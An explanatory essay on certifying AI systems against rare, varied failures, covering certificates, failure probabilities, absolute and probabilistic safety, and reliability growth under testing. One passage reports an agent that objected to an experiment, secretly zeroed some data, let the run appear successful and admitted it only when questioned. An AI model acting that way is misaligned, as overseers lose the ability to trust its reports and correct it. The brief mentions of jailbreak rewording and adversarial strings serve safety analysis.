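# Certifying AI systems when failures are spread across very large input spaces

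## Inputs, failures and certificates

To certify a product, a responsible person or body examines it and signs a statement that it is fit for a particular use. Lifts, bridges and aircraft all go through some version of this process, and lawmakers have begun to extend it to artificial intelligence. AI models are hard to certify because they can receive so many different inputs. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, accepts any text, and often images and files too, so nobody can test more than a tiny share of its possible inputs before release. Some of the untested inputs may cause failures, which may be rare and have little in common. Whether anyone can still certify such a system as safe depends partly on what "safe" means and partly on a few ideas from statistics and engineering practice.

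### What a certificate contains

A certificate is a signed statement that a named system meets a stated requirement within a stated scope of use. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, lists what a certificate must show. IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014) reproduces the list: the names and addresses of the certifier and the client, the date, the scope, any expiry date, and the signature of a person who takes responsibility. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary page *Scope of certification* gives the standard's definition of scope, which covers the product, the certification scheme and the standards that the product meets. The evidence mostly stays in the certifier's files. The certifier must write up its evaluation results, and whoever makes the final decision must have had no part in the evaluation.

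Certifying a lift takes only a few tests. Under *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), an inspector from a "notified body", an organisation officially authorised to do such checks, runs the lift empty and at maximum load, checks the safety devices with the power on and then off, and loads the lift to 1.25 times its rated load. If nothing has bent or deteriorated, the body issues a certificate that lists the tests. In Britain, *The Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998* (1998) also require the report of each later examination to give the safe working load and the latest date for the next examination.

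A bridge certificate can rest on even less physical testing. Bristol City Council's *Design and Check Certificate* is a form for highway structures. The engineers who sign it certify that they used "reasonable professional skill and care" to make the design comply with agreed standards and to carry it accurately into numbered drawings, but they do not promise that the bridge will never fall.

Such limited evidence is enough because a lift that holds 1.25 times its rated load will also hold every lighter load, so one test at the extreme covers a whole range of conditions. Prompts, the inputs that people type into a language model, have no such order, and software can treat two nearly identical inputs quite differently. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which small formatting changes that preserved the meaning of harmful requests switched leading language models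 between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20 percent.

Legislators have still applied the old form of certificate to AI. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject, notified bodies certify certain high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* text, the certificate must give the provider's name and address, the conclusions of the examination, any conditions for its validity and the data that identify the system. The wording is very close to what *Directive 2014/33/EU* prescribes for the safety components of lifts. If the provider plans a change that could affect compliance, the notified body must assess it, which is a heavier burden for constantly revised software than for a lift. The provider also signs a declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex V* lists what the declaration must contain.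 Neither list includes a failure rate. Levy and Perl propose that an authority should set an acceptable failure probability and a domain of inputs before testing starts, and they report that no major framework for AI yet quantifies acceptable risk.

Suppose that a company has built a general assistant and wants an authority's approval before releasing it. The assistant answers questions, reads images and documents, and can work as an agent, searching the web, running code and sending messages on a user's behalf. The company expects a million uses a day at launch and a billion a day if the product succeeds. The certificate would have to name the exact version of the model and its settings. Its scope would be general use by the public, its requirement would be a limit on how often the assistant fails seriously, and its evidence would be a programme of tests. An official at the authority would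 sign it.

### How many inputs there are

The input space is the set of all inputs that a system can receive. For a language model one can calculate its size. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, accordingly describe it as a function on V^C, the set of all sequences of C tokens from a vocabulary V. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of exactly 100 tokens (a short paragraph), the number of possible prompts is

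50,000^100 ≈ 10^470.

By mid-2025, ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Testing at that rate for a thousand years would cover about 10^15 prompts, a negligible fraction of the possible inputs.

Most of those 10^470 sequences are gibberish that nobody would type, so the figure overstates the practical problem. But even if only two tokens made sense at each of the 100 positions, about 10^30 prompts would remain, and getting through them at 2.5 billion a day would take more than a billion billion years.

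The assistant's real input space is far larger. Each additional token multiplies the count by 50,000, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 10^4,699 possible forms. Current models accept contexts many times longer, including whole documents and the earlier turns of a conversation. Some inputs also contain images, and even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has roughly 10^362,500 possible forms. Multimedia is the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

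Agents are also harder to certify because some of their inputs do not exist until they act. When an agent opens a web page or runs a program, the result becomes part of its input, so strangers write some of what it reads, and its actions affect what it reads next. A tester therefore cannot list all the inputs in advance, even in principle.

Certifiers usually make claims about probabilities instead of trying to cover the whole input space. *Lumos* (2025), a paper on certifying language-model systems, gives the typical form of such a claim, which is that the probability of a safe response, over some stated distribution of prompts, is at least 0.99. The meaning of such a claim depends on the distribution and on what "probability" refers to.

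### Two sources of chance

The operational distribution describes how often each kind of input arises in real use. Companies measure it coarsely. According to the United Nations University summary, more than 70 percent of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work and about one in ten involved tutoring. OpenAI publishes a breakdown, with data from September 2026, into messages that ask for information, request some piece of work or only express something. Testers can use shares like these to choose a sensible mix of prompts, but not to work out how often someone sends a disastrous prompt that occurs once in ten million. An assistant awaiting approval has no record of general public use yet, so the authority has to guess from similar products or from a trial.

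The failure probability, p, is the chance that one input drawn from the operational distribution leads to a failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines p formally for models that always return the same answer to the same input. Each input x has a probability P(x) of arising in use and a mark of 1 if the model's answer is wrong or 0 if it is right. The sum of these marks, each multiplied by P(x), is the long-run proportion of failures.

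Language models usually do not return the same answer twice. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, the software draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. One prompt can therefore lead to a harmless answer on Monday and a harmful one on Tuesday. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of an input as the chance that a randomly sampled output shows the behaviour in question. Writing e(x) for it, with failure as the behaviour, gives

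p = sum over all inputs x of P(x) · e(x).

The failure probability is thus the model's elicitation probability e(x), averaged over the distribution P(x) of inputs that users actually send.

Two versions of the assistant show why the share of inputs that can fail should be kept separate from how often each one fails. Suppose that in the first version, one input in 10,000 concerns mixing household chemicals, and the assistant gives a dangerous answer to such inputs one time in a hundred and never fails elsewhere. Then the overall failure probability p is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or 10^-6. In the second version, one input in a million always triggers a dangerous answer, so p is again 10^-6. A tester who tries a chemicals question once on the first version will probably see nothing wrong, but a user who sends it a hundred times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. In the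 second version, a single trial of a bad input would expose the fault, but the tester has to find such an input first.

Small elicitation probabilities are common, at least on prompts that ask for harm outright. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without wording designed to evade their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always taking the most probable next token, 1.6 percent of its answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request at random, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

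Failure rates can also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into each draw. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, one prompt gave no harmful outputs at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. However, in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), three of four models had broadly stable failure rates across temperatures, and the fourth failed less often as the temperature rose. A certificate for the assistant should probably name its temperature, because the failure rate may differ at other temperatures.

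### What scale does to a small probability

If each use fails with probability p, the expected number of failures in n uses is np. If the uses are also independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Take p = 10^-6, one failure in a million uses, which sounds excellent. The figures for the assistant are then:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
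|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a test set) | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million (a day at launch) | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion (a day at full scale) | 1,000 | certain, for all practical purposes |

For the billion uses, the chance of a day without failures is below 10^-434. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues approximate the chance of a failure in the middle case as np, which equals 1. This approximation is accurate only when np is well below 1. When the expected number of failures is exactly one, a little over a third of days have none.

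The top row shows the usual situation before release. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find no failures in an assistant that later fails a thousand times a day. At a billion uses a day, p would have to be 10^-9 to reduce the expected number of failures to one a day.

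Real uses are not quite independent. Thousands of people may ask about the same news story on the same afternoon, or copy the same trick from a forum. The expected number of failures is still np, because expected values add whether or not the events are linked. But the chance of at least one failure changes. When failures cluster, more days have none, and the days that do have failures have more of them on average.

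### Who decides what counts as a failure

These quantities are defined only once a judge, which can be a person, program or model, decides which outputs are failures. Nazeri and colleagues say the usual options are a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier (often itself a language model) or human moderators. Word lists take little compute but are crude. In one of their measures, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as useful to someone making a dangerous substance if it contained a certain keyword, so a warning that mentioned the keyword would also count. Angell and colleagues used a judge that gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful.

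The definition of failure can change which model looks better. The stress-testing paper computed failure rates under several definitions on 90 prompts, with 9,000 generated answers per model. The broader definitions also counted gibberish and answers that merely failed to refuse, and the ratios between the models' failure rates changed with the definition.

When failures are rare, even a good judge can raise far more false alarms than it finds real failures. If the assistant's true failure probability is 10^-6 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will raise about a thousand false alarms for every real failure, and someone has to read them all. False alarms could also have inflated the results from repeated sampling. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, over 10,000 samples, flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests even if the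 model never failed. The figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9 percent, which suggests that the judge did better than that. If its false alarm rate was the same for every request and every model, it cannot have been much above one in 50,000, and in that case most of the 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B reflects real failures. Conversely, a judge that overlooks half of the real failures makes the assistant look twice as safe as it is.

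A count of failures also leaves out their severity. A wrong train time and a working recipe for a poison each add one to the total. Harm may well be heavy-tailed, with a few extreme cases causing a large share of it. If so, a low overall failure rate is a poor guide to the total damage. An authority can partly address this by setting different requirements for different kinds of failure. For the general assistant, suppose the authority leaves everyday mistakes to the market and counts only serious failures in p, meaning answers or actions that could injure someone or do irreversible damage.

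## Three meanings of "safe"

An official who declares the general assistant safe might mean that it never fails seriously, that it fails rarely enough, or that its benefits justify the harm it may still do. These claims need different evidence, and people who use "safe" for all three can easily misunderstand each other.

### Absolute, probabilistic and acceptable safety

A system is absolutely safe if no input in its scope can cause a failure, meaning that the elicitation probability e(x) is 0 for every input x in scope. A single input that sometimes triggers a failure makes the claim false, even if nobody ever sends it. Once the authority has fixed the scope and the definition of a failure, absolute safety depends only on the system.

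A system is probabilistically safe if its failure probability p is below a threshold, θ. This is also either true or false, but it depends on both the system and the operational distribution. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 questions about medicine doses and never fails otherwise. If one public message in 10,000 is about doses, p is 10^-7. In a hospital where half of all messages are about doses, p is 5 × 10^-4. With a threshold of 10^-6, the model is probabilistically safe for the public but not for the hospital.

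A system is acceptably safe if the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits. Somebody has to judge how much harm a given benefit is worth. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call this a social and political issue that depends on who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. They note that societies seem to tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains. Two officials could agree on every fact about the assistant, including the exact value of p, and still disagree about whether to accept it.

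Absolute safety implies probabilistic safety for any mix of inputs within the scope, because p is then zero. It does not guarantee acceptability, because a system can do harm that the definition of failure leaves out. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a research assistant that works exactly as intended for someone planning a biological weapon.

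### A yes-or-no decision on graded evidence

The authority must either approve or refuse the assistant, but safety itself can still be a matter of degree. A bridge keeper must likewise let a lorry cross or turn it back, although weight varies continuously. An official can also be unsure of the answer to a yes-or-no question. The assistant's p is either below 10^-6 or not, but after a round of tests the official may be only 90 percent confident that it is below.

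Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, separates uncertainty "in the world" from uncertainty "about the world". Nobody can predict a coin's next toss, however well they know the coin, but they can become more confident about whether it is fair by tossing it more times. For the assistant, p is the chance that the next use fails, while the official's confidence about p depends on the evidence so far.

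Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want an assurance case, their broader term for a safety case, to show both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. Their earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), makes the same distinction for absolute claims. A developer can claim that a system has no faults, and an assessor can assign a subjective probability to that claim.

Elementary decision theory shows how a degree of confidence can lead to a yes or a no. Let c be the official's confidence that the assistant meets its requirement, L the cost of approving an assistant that does not, and B the cost of refusing one that does. Approval has the lower expected cost when (1 − c) · L < c · B, which is the same as

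c > L / (L + B).

If a wrong approval would be 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the official should approve only when c is above 0.95. This cut-off is separate from the threshold θ, so an official can be right to refuse an assistant that meets θ because the evidence was too weak. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* similarly argues that a metal rod in a car is just as safe if no safety standard for it exists, but that using it without one would be foolish.

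In practice c is hard to determine. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the *Assurance 2.0* method to advanced AI and concludes that comparative judgments can still inform a deployment decision when nobody can assign an absolute probability to the main claim. It also matters whether the authority can undo a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby would ask how much harm a bad approval could do before anyone noticed. The company could withdraw a chatbot within hours, but it could not recall the messages and payments that an agent had already sent.

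### The probability of perfection

Bev Littlewood, a software reliability researcher, found a way to connect absolute claims with probabilistic ones while addressing a puzzle in aviation. Under DO-178B, an older set of guidelines for airborne software, developers had to meet 57 objectives if a software failure would be "major", 65 if it would be "hazardous" and 66 if it would be "catastrophic". Rushby associates these classes with failure rates of about 10^-5, 10^-7 and 10^-9. The objectives mostly concern getting the software right, and it is hard to see how meeting one more of them could make failures a hundred times rarer.

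Littlewood answered that the additional work raises confidence that the software has no faults. Rushby calls such software perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long people use it. Perfection is stronger than correctness, because a program can meet its written requirements exactly and still fail if the requirements are wrong.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, turn this into a formula. Let q be the assessor's credence that the system has no faults, and let p be the failure probability that it has if it does contain faults. A system without faults is certain to survive n uses. One with faults survives n independent uses with probability (1 − p)^n. Weighting the two cases by their credences gives

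chance of surviving n uses = q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n.

As n grows, (1 − p)^n shrinks towards zero, but q stays where it is. With p = 10^-4, the chances of surviving without a failure are:

| Uses | q = 0.9 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 93.7% | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 90.0% | 0.005% |
| 1 million | 90.0% | practically zero |

The credence q can replace a lot of testing. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a system that will face 10,000 independent demands over its lifetime. To be 90 percent sure that it will never cause an accident, a developer would have to show a failure probability of 10^-5 or less per demand. A 90 percent credence that the system has no faults gives at least the same assurance. The developer also doesn't need to know the operational distribution, because a system without faults works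 under every distribution over the same range of inputs.

However, a high q does not limit how often the software might fail if it does have faults. Strigini and Povyakalo suppose that avionics software has a 90 percent chance of being free of catastrophic faults, and that if it does have them it fails on 1 percent of flights. They expect most people to find this unacceptable, although the 90 percent alone would satisfy the official wording, that such failures are not anticipated in the life of all aeroplanes of one type. Certifiers therefore also want evidence that p would be small. Rushby and colleagues suggest that this evidence need only be enough to cover, say, the first six months of a small fleet. Six months without a failure then provide evidence to support the next six months of a larger fleet. They presented this as a model of how aviation certification already works, and proposed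 asking certifiers whether they found it plausible.

An assessor also needs grounds for q. One source is the record of earlier products from the same process, but Strigini and Povyakalo point out that an old product with a clean record may still contain a fault that nobody has triggered. They expect developers to build fault-free products mainly when the products are inherently simple.

If testers have already seen a model fail on an input in scope, q is zero and the right-hand column of the table applies. If p is 10^-4, the assistant is practically certain to fail at least once during its launch day of a million uses. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, look for the lowest survival probability consistent with an assessor's evidence. After even one failure, a cautious assessor has to rule out perfection,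 and the survival probability they can guarantee tends to zero as the number of future uses grows.

Perfection may still be a realistic aim for a small program that checks what the model does. Suppose an assistant can make payments, and a simple monitor blocks any payment above a fixed limit. The assistant attempts a forbidden payment once in 10,000 uses, and an assessor is 99 percent confident that the monitor is perfect. Rushby reports a result that allows the assessor to multiply the rate of attempts by the 1 percent chance that the monitor is imperfect. The chance of a forbidden payment is then at most 10^-4 × 0.01, or 10^-6 per use. Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs would be a mistake, because both may fail on the same difficult inputs. The 10^-6 figure is an average over a 99 percent chance that no forbidden payment ever gets through and a 1 percent chance that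 up to one use in 10,000 leads to one.

### Why absolute safety is out of reach for general-purpose models

The case against certifying a general-purpose model as absolutely safe has four premises:

1. The certificate would claim that no input in scope causes a failure.
2. The scope of a general-purpose model covers almost anything that a member of the public might send.
3. Existing models fail on some of those inputs, and when developers repair the failures they find, they gain no good reason to believe that none are left.
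4. A certifier may sign only what the evidence supports.

Therefore, no certifier can honestly sign the certificate. If testers have already seen the model fail, the claim is false. If the model is new and nobody has found a failure yet, the claim might be true, but the certifier doesn't have adequate grounds for making it.

Most of the dispute is likely to be over the claim about failures and repairs. Angell and colleagues obtained harmful answers by repeated sampling, which supports the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that training can only imperfectly suppress a language model's harmful outputs, because there are "huge numbers of individually rare defects".

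There is also a mathematical reason. The standard function that turns a model's scores into token probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. If the software draws from the whole vocabulary, any finite text has some chance of following any prompt, so a question about train times could produce a recipe for poison. On a strict reading, e(x) is above zero for every input. Developers can avoid this by discarding unlikely tokens before each draw or by always taking the most probable one. But the chance may be far too small to matter, which suggests that absolute safety is a poor requirement for a system that works by random sampling.

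The argument does not rule out every absolute claim. It relies on the record of existing models, not on a theorem about undecidability, so it might not apply to a future kind of model. An authority could also define failure narrowly. "The assistant never makes a payment above the limit" is an absolute claim about a general-purpose system, and a good enough monitor might well make it true. "The assistant never gives dangerous advice" is much harder to support, because nobody can write a simple program that recognises all dangerous advice.

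### Replacing absolute safety with probabilistic safety

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue that engineers should give up absolute safety as the goal for complex robots and self-driving cars. The number of situations to check grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the surroundings, so a proof that covers every situation takes too much computation or must rely on overcautious assumptions. To their knowledge, nobody has established that a self-driving car will never crash in real traffic.

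He and colleagues do not trust ordinary simulation testing either, though it is feasible, because the simulated car and roads differ from the real ones and the tests may underestimate the risk. They propose "provable probabilistic safety", which means proving that the expected failure rate is below a threshold, but the system may still fail in some rare situations. Engineers would then repeatedly improve the system and prove that it meets a lower threshold. The paper's example thresholds include 10^-9 per flight hour for aircraft and 10^-4 per item for robots that handle objects.

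The best objection is that the proof needs an operational distribution, which engineers have to estimate. The gap between estimate and reality that makes simulation untrustworthy can therefore undermine the proof too. He and his colleagues partly answer this objection. They propose to model weather and other drivers from data, and to assume the worst reasonable case for people who actively try to defeat the safety measures. They exclude attacks on the hardware and software.

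Their approach suits cars better than the general assistant, because engineers can record real traffic, while an unreleased assistant has no record of public use. In the example of medicine doses, moving the same model from the public to a hospital multiplied its failure probability by 5,000. A failure probability proved for the wrong distribution could be off by as much. A probabilistic certificate should therefore state the distribution it assumes, so that others can check whether real use still resembles it. A claim of absolute safety would still be false for a model that testers have seen fail.

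### Equal failure probabilities, unequal risks

Even with a known distribution, p leaves out information an authority would want. Two versions of the assistant could each have a failure probability of 10^-6. One always fails on a single topic, the use of a rare medicine, which accounts for one message in a million. The other fails once in a million uses on every topic. Neither is absolutely safe, and at any probabilistic threshold, either both pass or both fail.

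The two versions still carry different risks. In the version with the bad topic, all the harm falls on people who ask about that medicine, and every one of them gets a dangerous answer. If a news story makes the topic ten times as common, p rises tenfold in that version but does not change in the other. But the company can identify and block the bad topic. If the block works and the certificate excludes the medicine from its scope, that version becomes absolutely safe within the narrower scope. Excluding a topic would not help the version whose failures are spread across all topics. An authority might reasonably prefer either version, depending on whether the company has found the bad topic.

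Failures that occur equally often can also differ in how much harm they cause. A thousand serious failures a day might all be minor burns, or they might include several deaths. One remedy is to multiply each term of the sum for p by the severity of the harm, which gives the expected harm per use. He and colleagues note that their definition allows for such a graded score. But an authority then has to put burns and deaths on one scale, and Bloomfield and Rushby treat such comparisons as value judgments. Their example compares widespread distress from talking to a language model with the risk of pollution and injury from an AI-controlled chemical plant.

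A system can be probabilistically safe without being absolutely safe, and an attacker can exploit the difference. Suppose a certain string of 200 meaningless characters always makes the assistant give dangerous instructions, but no ordinary user would ever type it. The assistant is not absolutely safe, yet its failure probability in ordinary use is zero. If an attacker finds the string and one use in 10,000 then includes it, p becomes 10^-4 even though nobody has changed the model. Whether the assistant was probabilistically safe when it was approved depends on whether the authority's distribution included people searching for such strings.

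### Whether a model can be safe on its own

Attackers can sometimes cause harm without making a model fail. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider someone who asks a language model for an email about an urgent deadline, with a link for the recipient to click. If the link leads to a malicious page, this is a phishing attack, but the email is like millions of harmless ones and the page is not part of the model's input. To prevent such misuse within the model, developers would have to make it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, a question about AI safety is meaningful only if it specifies a context.

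Their argument also affects the definition of absolute safety. For the phishing email, e(x) has no definite value, because whether the output counts as a failure depends on facts that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. The authority has to specify the circumstances of use or tell the judge to ignore them. Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar view from engineering, that hazards lie in a system's environment, so the American aviation regulator assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

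The best objection is that some failures are failures in nearly every context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (O'Keefe, 2024) argues that intervening on the model itself sometimes makes sense, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for concerns that go beyond any particular application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. Anthropic described an example in 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, objected to an experiment and secretly replaced some of its data with zeros. It let the run appear successful and admitted the change only under direct questioning. This counts as a failure whatever the researchers planned to do with their results.

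Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim, which leaves room for this objection. They write mainly about misuse, say their argument applies less strongly to other failures, and accept that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material in any context. Aviation practice also supports a middle position, since the American regulator certifies engines and propellers as well as whole aircraft. For the assistant, an authority could test the model for sabotage, which is wrong in any context. Phishing would need defences elsewhere, such as the email scanners and lists of malicious addresses that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and a certificate for the model alone could not cover those.

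## Why rare and varied failures resist testing and repair

When a test exposes a dangerous answer, the company will normally repair the assistant and test again. How long this takes to bring the failure probability p below a given threshold depends on the faults behind the failures. A fault is a defect that makes a system fail on certain inputs, such as a wrong dose that a model has learned for one medicine. Repeated testing and repair quickly improves a system with a few common faults, but may hardly improve one with a vast number of rare faults.

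### Three quantities that can have heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if rare extreme cases account for a large share of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike height. One billionaire in a stadium may own more than the rest of the crowd combined, but the tallest spectator adds almost nothing to the crowd's total height.

The frequencies of an AI system's faults can have a heavy tail made up of the rarest faults. Suppose that users run into three faults once a day each, and into 100,000 others once every ten years each. Together, the rare faults cause about 27 failures a day, roughly nine times as many as the common ones.

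Elicitation probabilities can also vary enormously from one input to another. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied data from repeated attempts to make leading models comply with 159 harmful prompts. For any one prompt, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average over all prompts shrank much more slowly, as a power of k, because a small fraction of the prompts had a tiny chance of success per attempt. Llama 3 8B had no such tail of rarely successful prompts, and every prompt worked on it within the permitted number of attempts. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording can also change a prompt's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude.

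The harm from each failure can also have a heavy tail. This is separate from how rare the faults are, since a fault that appears once in ten years may cause only a small burn.

### Diminishing returns

Number the assistant's faults 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write p_i for the chance that one use triggers fault i. Assume that no use triggers two faults at once, that testers draw inputs from the operational distribution and notice every failure, and that the company repairs each fault perfectly as soon as it appears. Fault i then survives t tests only if none of them triggers it, which has probability (1 − p_i)^t. A surviving fault adds p_i to the failure probability, so after t tests the expected failure probability is

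sum over all faults i of p_i · (1 − p_i)^t.

For a heavy-tailed example, let p_i = 0.01/i². The most common fault appears once in 100 uses, the tenth once in 10,000 and the hundredth once in a million. There are infinitely many faults, but their probabilities add up to only 0.0164. After t tests, faults with p_i far above 1/t have almost certainly appeared, and faults with p_i far below 1/t almost certainly have not. The boundary between them, where p_i = 1/t, is at i = 0.1√t. The probabilities of the faults beyond position i add up to roughly 0.01/i, which is 0.1/√t at the boundary. Replacing the sum with an integral gives a more accurate figure of 0.089/√t.

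Now take a system with the same total but only 100 faults, all equally common. Its expected failure probability falls exponentially:

| Tests | Heavy-tailed faults | 100 equal faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0164 | 0.0164 |
| 1,000 | 0.0028 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0032 |
| 100,000 | 0.0003 | 0.000000001 |
| 1 million | 0.00009 | practically zero |

The heavy-tailed system improves faster at first, so early progress is a poor guide to later progress. The company finds about 17 faults in the first 10,000 tests, and repairing them removes 95 percent of the failure probability. The next 990,000 tests reveal about 160 more faults, which account for most of the remaining 5 percent. Reaching a failure probability of 10^-6 would take about 8 billion tests, and each further tenfold improvement would take a hundred times as many.

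*Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (2026) explains that each failure lowers the future failure rate by a fixed amount in the Jelinski–Moranda model of software reliability, whereas each successive failure lowers it by less in Littlewood's model.

Faults that are all equally rare can be just as hard to remove if there are enough of them. Koopman (2018), a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, compares two cars that each meet one dangerous surprise per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, so a billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing reveals only 1 percent of them, and after those are fixed, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

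After t tests, a single fault adds at most about 1/(e·t) to the expected failure rate, where e is 2.718, because a very common fault will already have appeared and been fixed, while a very rare one adds little. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, conclude that a program that starts with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most N/(e·t). Engineers can use this bound without knowing how common each fault is, but they need an estimate of N, which they can base on experience with similar programs. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate the number of faults in a language model, and if N is enormous, the bound is too loose to be useful at any practical t. For Koopman's 100,000 surprises, it still allows one surprise every 27,000 miles after a billion miles of testing.

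### Evidence from conventional software

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give figures from the testing of a military-style command and control system. After various numbers of failures, they used a reliability model to estimate the mean time to the next failure, and compared it with the total running time so far:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to failure | Ratio |
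|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. This is close to the square-root law in the heavy-tailed example, where twelve times as much testing gives about 3.5 times the reliability. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that the table covers one program and depends on one model, but say they have consistently seen the same diminishing returns in their own work.

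Frequent faults tend to appear early, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing them prevents fewer failures. In Edward Adams's study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. No test programme on a single machine would find such a fault, but across 5,000 customers' machines each one would appear about once a year.

Researchers disagree about the exact shape of the tail. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, argue that for large systems the chance that the next test fails usually falls as k/t, where k is a constant. In Adams's data they found this pattern among the rarer faults, and a distribution like the one in the 0.01/i² example among the more frequent ones. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability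 Prediction*, favour a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the fault rates follow a bell curve. They report that it fits Adams's data better than his own power law. For seven IBM and Stratus products, the standard deviation of these logarithms ranged from 2.6 to 3.5. At a value of 3, a fault one standard deviation above the median appears 20 times as often as one at the median.

The disagreement matters for extrapolation. To reduce the failure probability from 10^-4 to 10^-6, a company would need 100 times as much testing under the k/t law and 10,000 times as much under the square-root law. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely rare faults than a power law, so long testing would eventually reduce the failure probability faster.

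The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, shows that a falling rate of discovery can also reflect how people search. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) found that code of a given age needed fixing at a nearly constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and that the rate was much lower for older code. In 2026, as AI tools for finding bugs spread, the rate for code more than six months old rose sharply, and from July to September it was 3.9 times the norm for its age. The median age of fixed security bugs rose from a little over three years to 4.9 years. Some of the increase may reflect faster repair, since Beale counted completed fixes. But many of these faults had evidently been in the code for years while it looked increasingly reliable.

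### Estimating the faults that testers have not found

A count of rare discoveries can indicate how much is still missing. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where Allied codebreakers needed to estimate the frequencies of rare items, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure is

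(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests).

In t + 1 tests, the chance that fault i appears exactly once is (t + 1) · p_i · (1 − p_i)^t. Summing this over all faults gives the expected number of faults seen once, and dividing by t + 1 leaves the sum of p_i · (1 − p_i)^t. *Forking* (2026) notes, for a similar problem in text prediction, that this sum is exactly the expected rate of kinds that t tests would miss. The same sum is the failure probability that remains after t tests with perfect repair.

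Suppose the company runs 10,000 tests on the assistant and gets 164 failures. Testers trace them to 17 faults, nine of which appeared only once. The estimate is 9/10,000, or 0.0009, so even if the company repairs all 17 faults perfectly, it should expect about nine failures in the next 10,000 uses. These results are typical for the heavy-tailed example, and the estimate agrees with the table. The testers have to finish the round before anyone repairs anything, because a fault the company has already removed cannot appear a second time.

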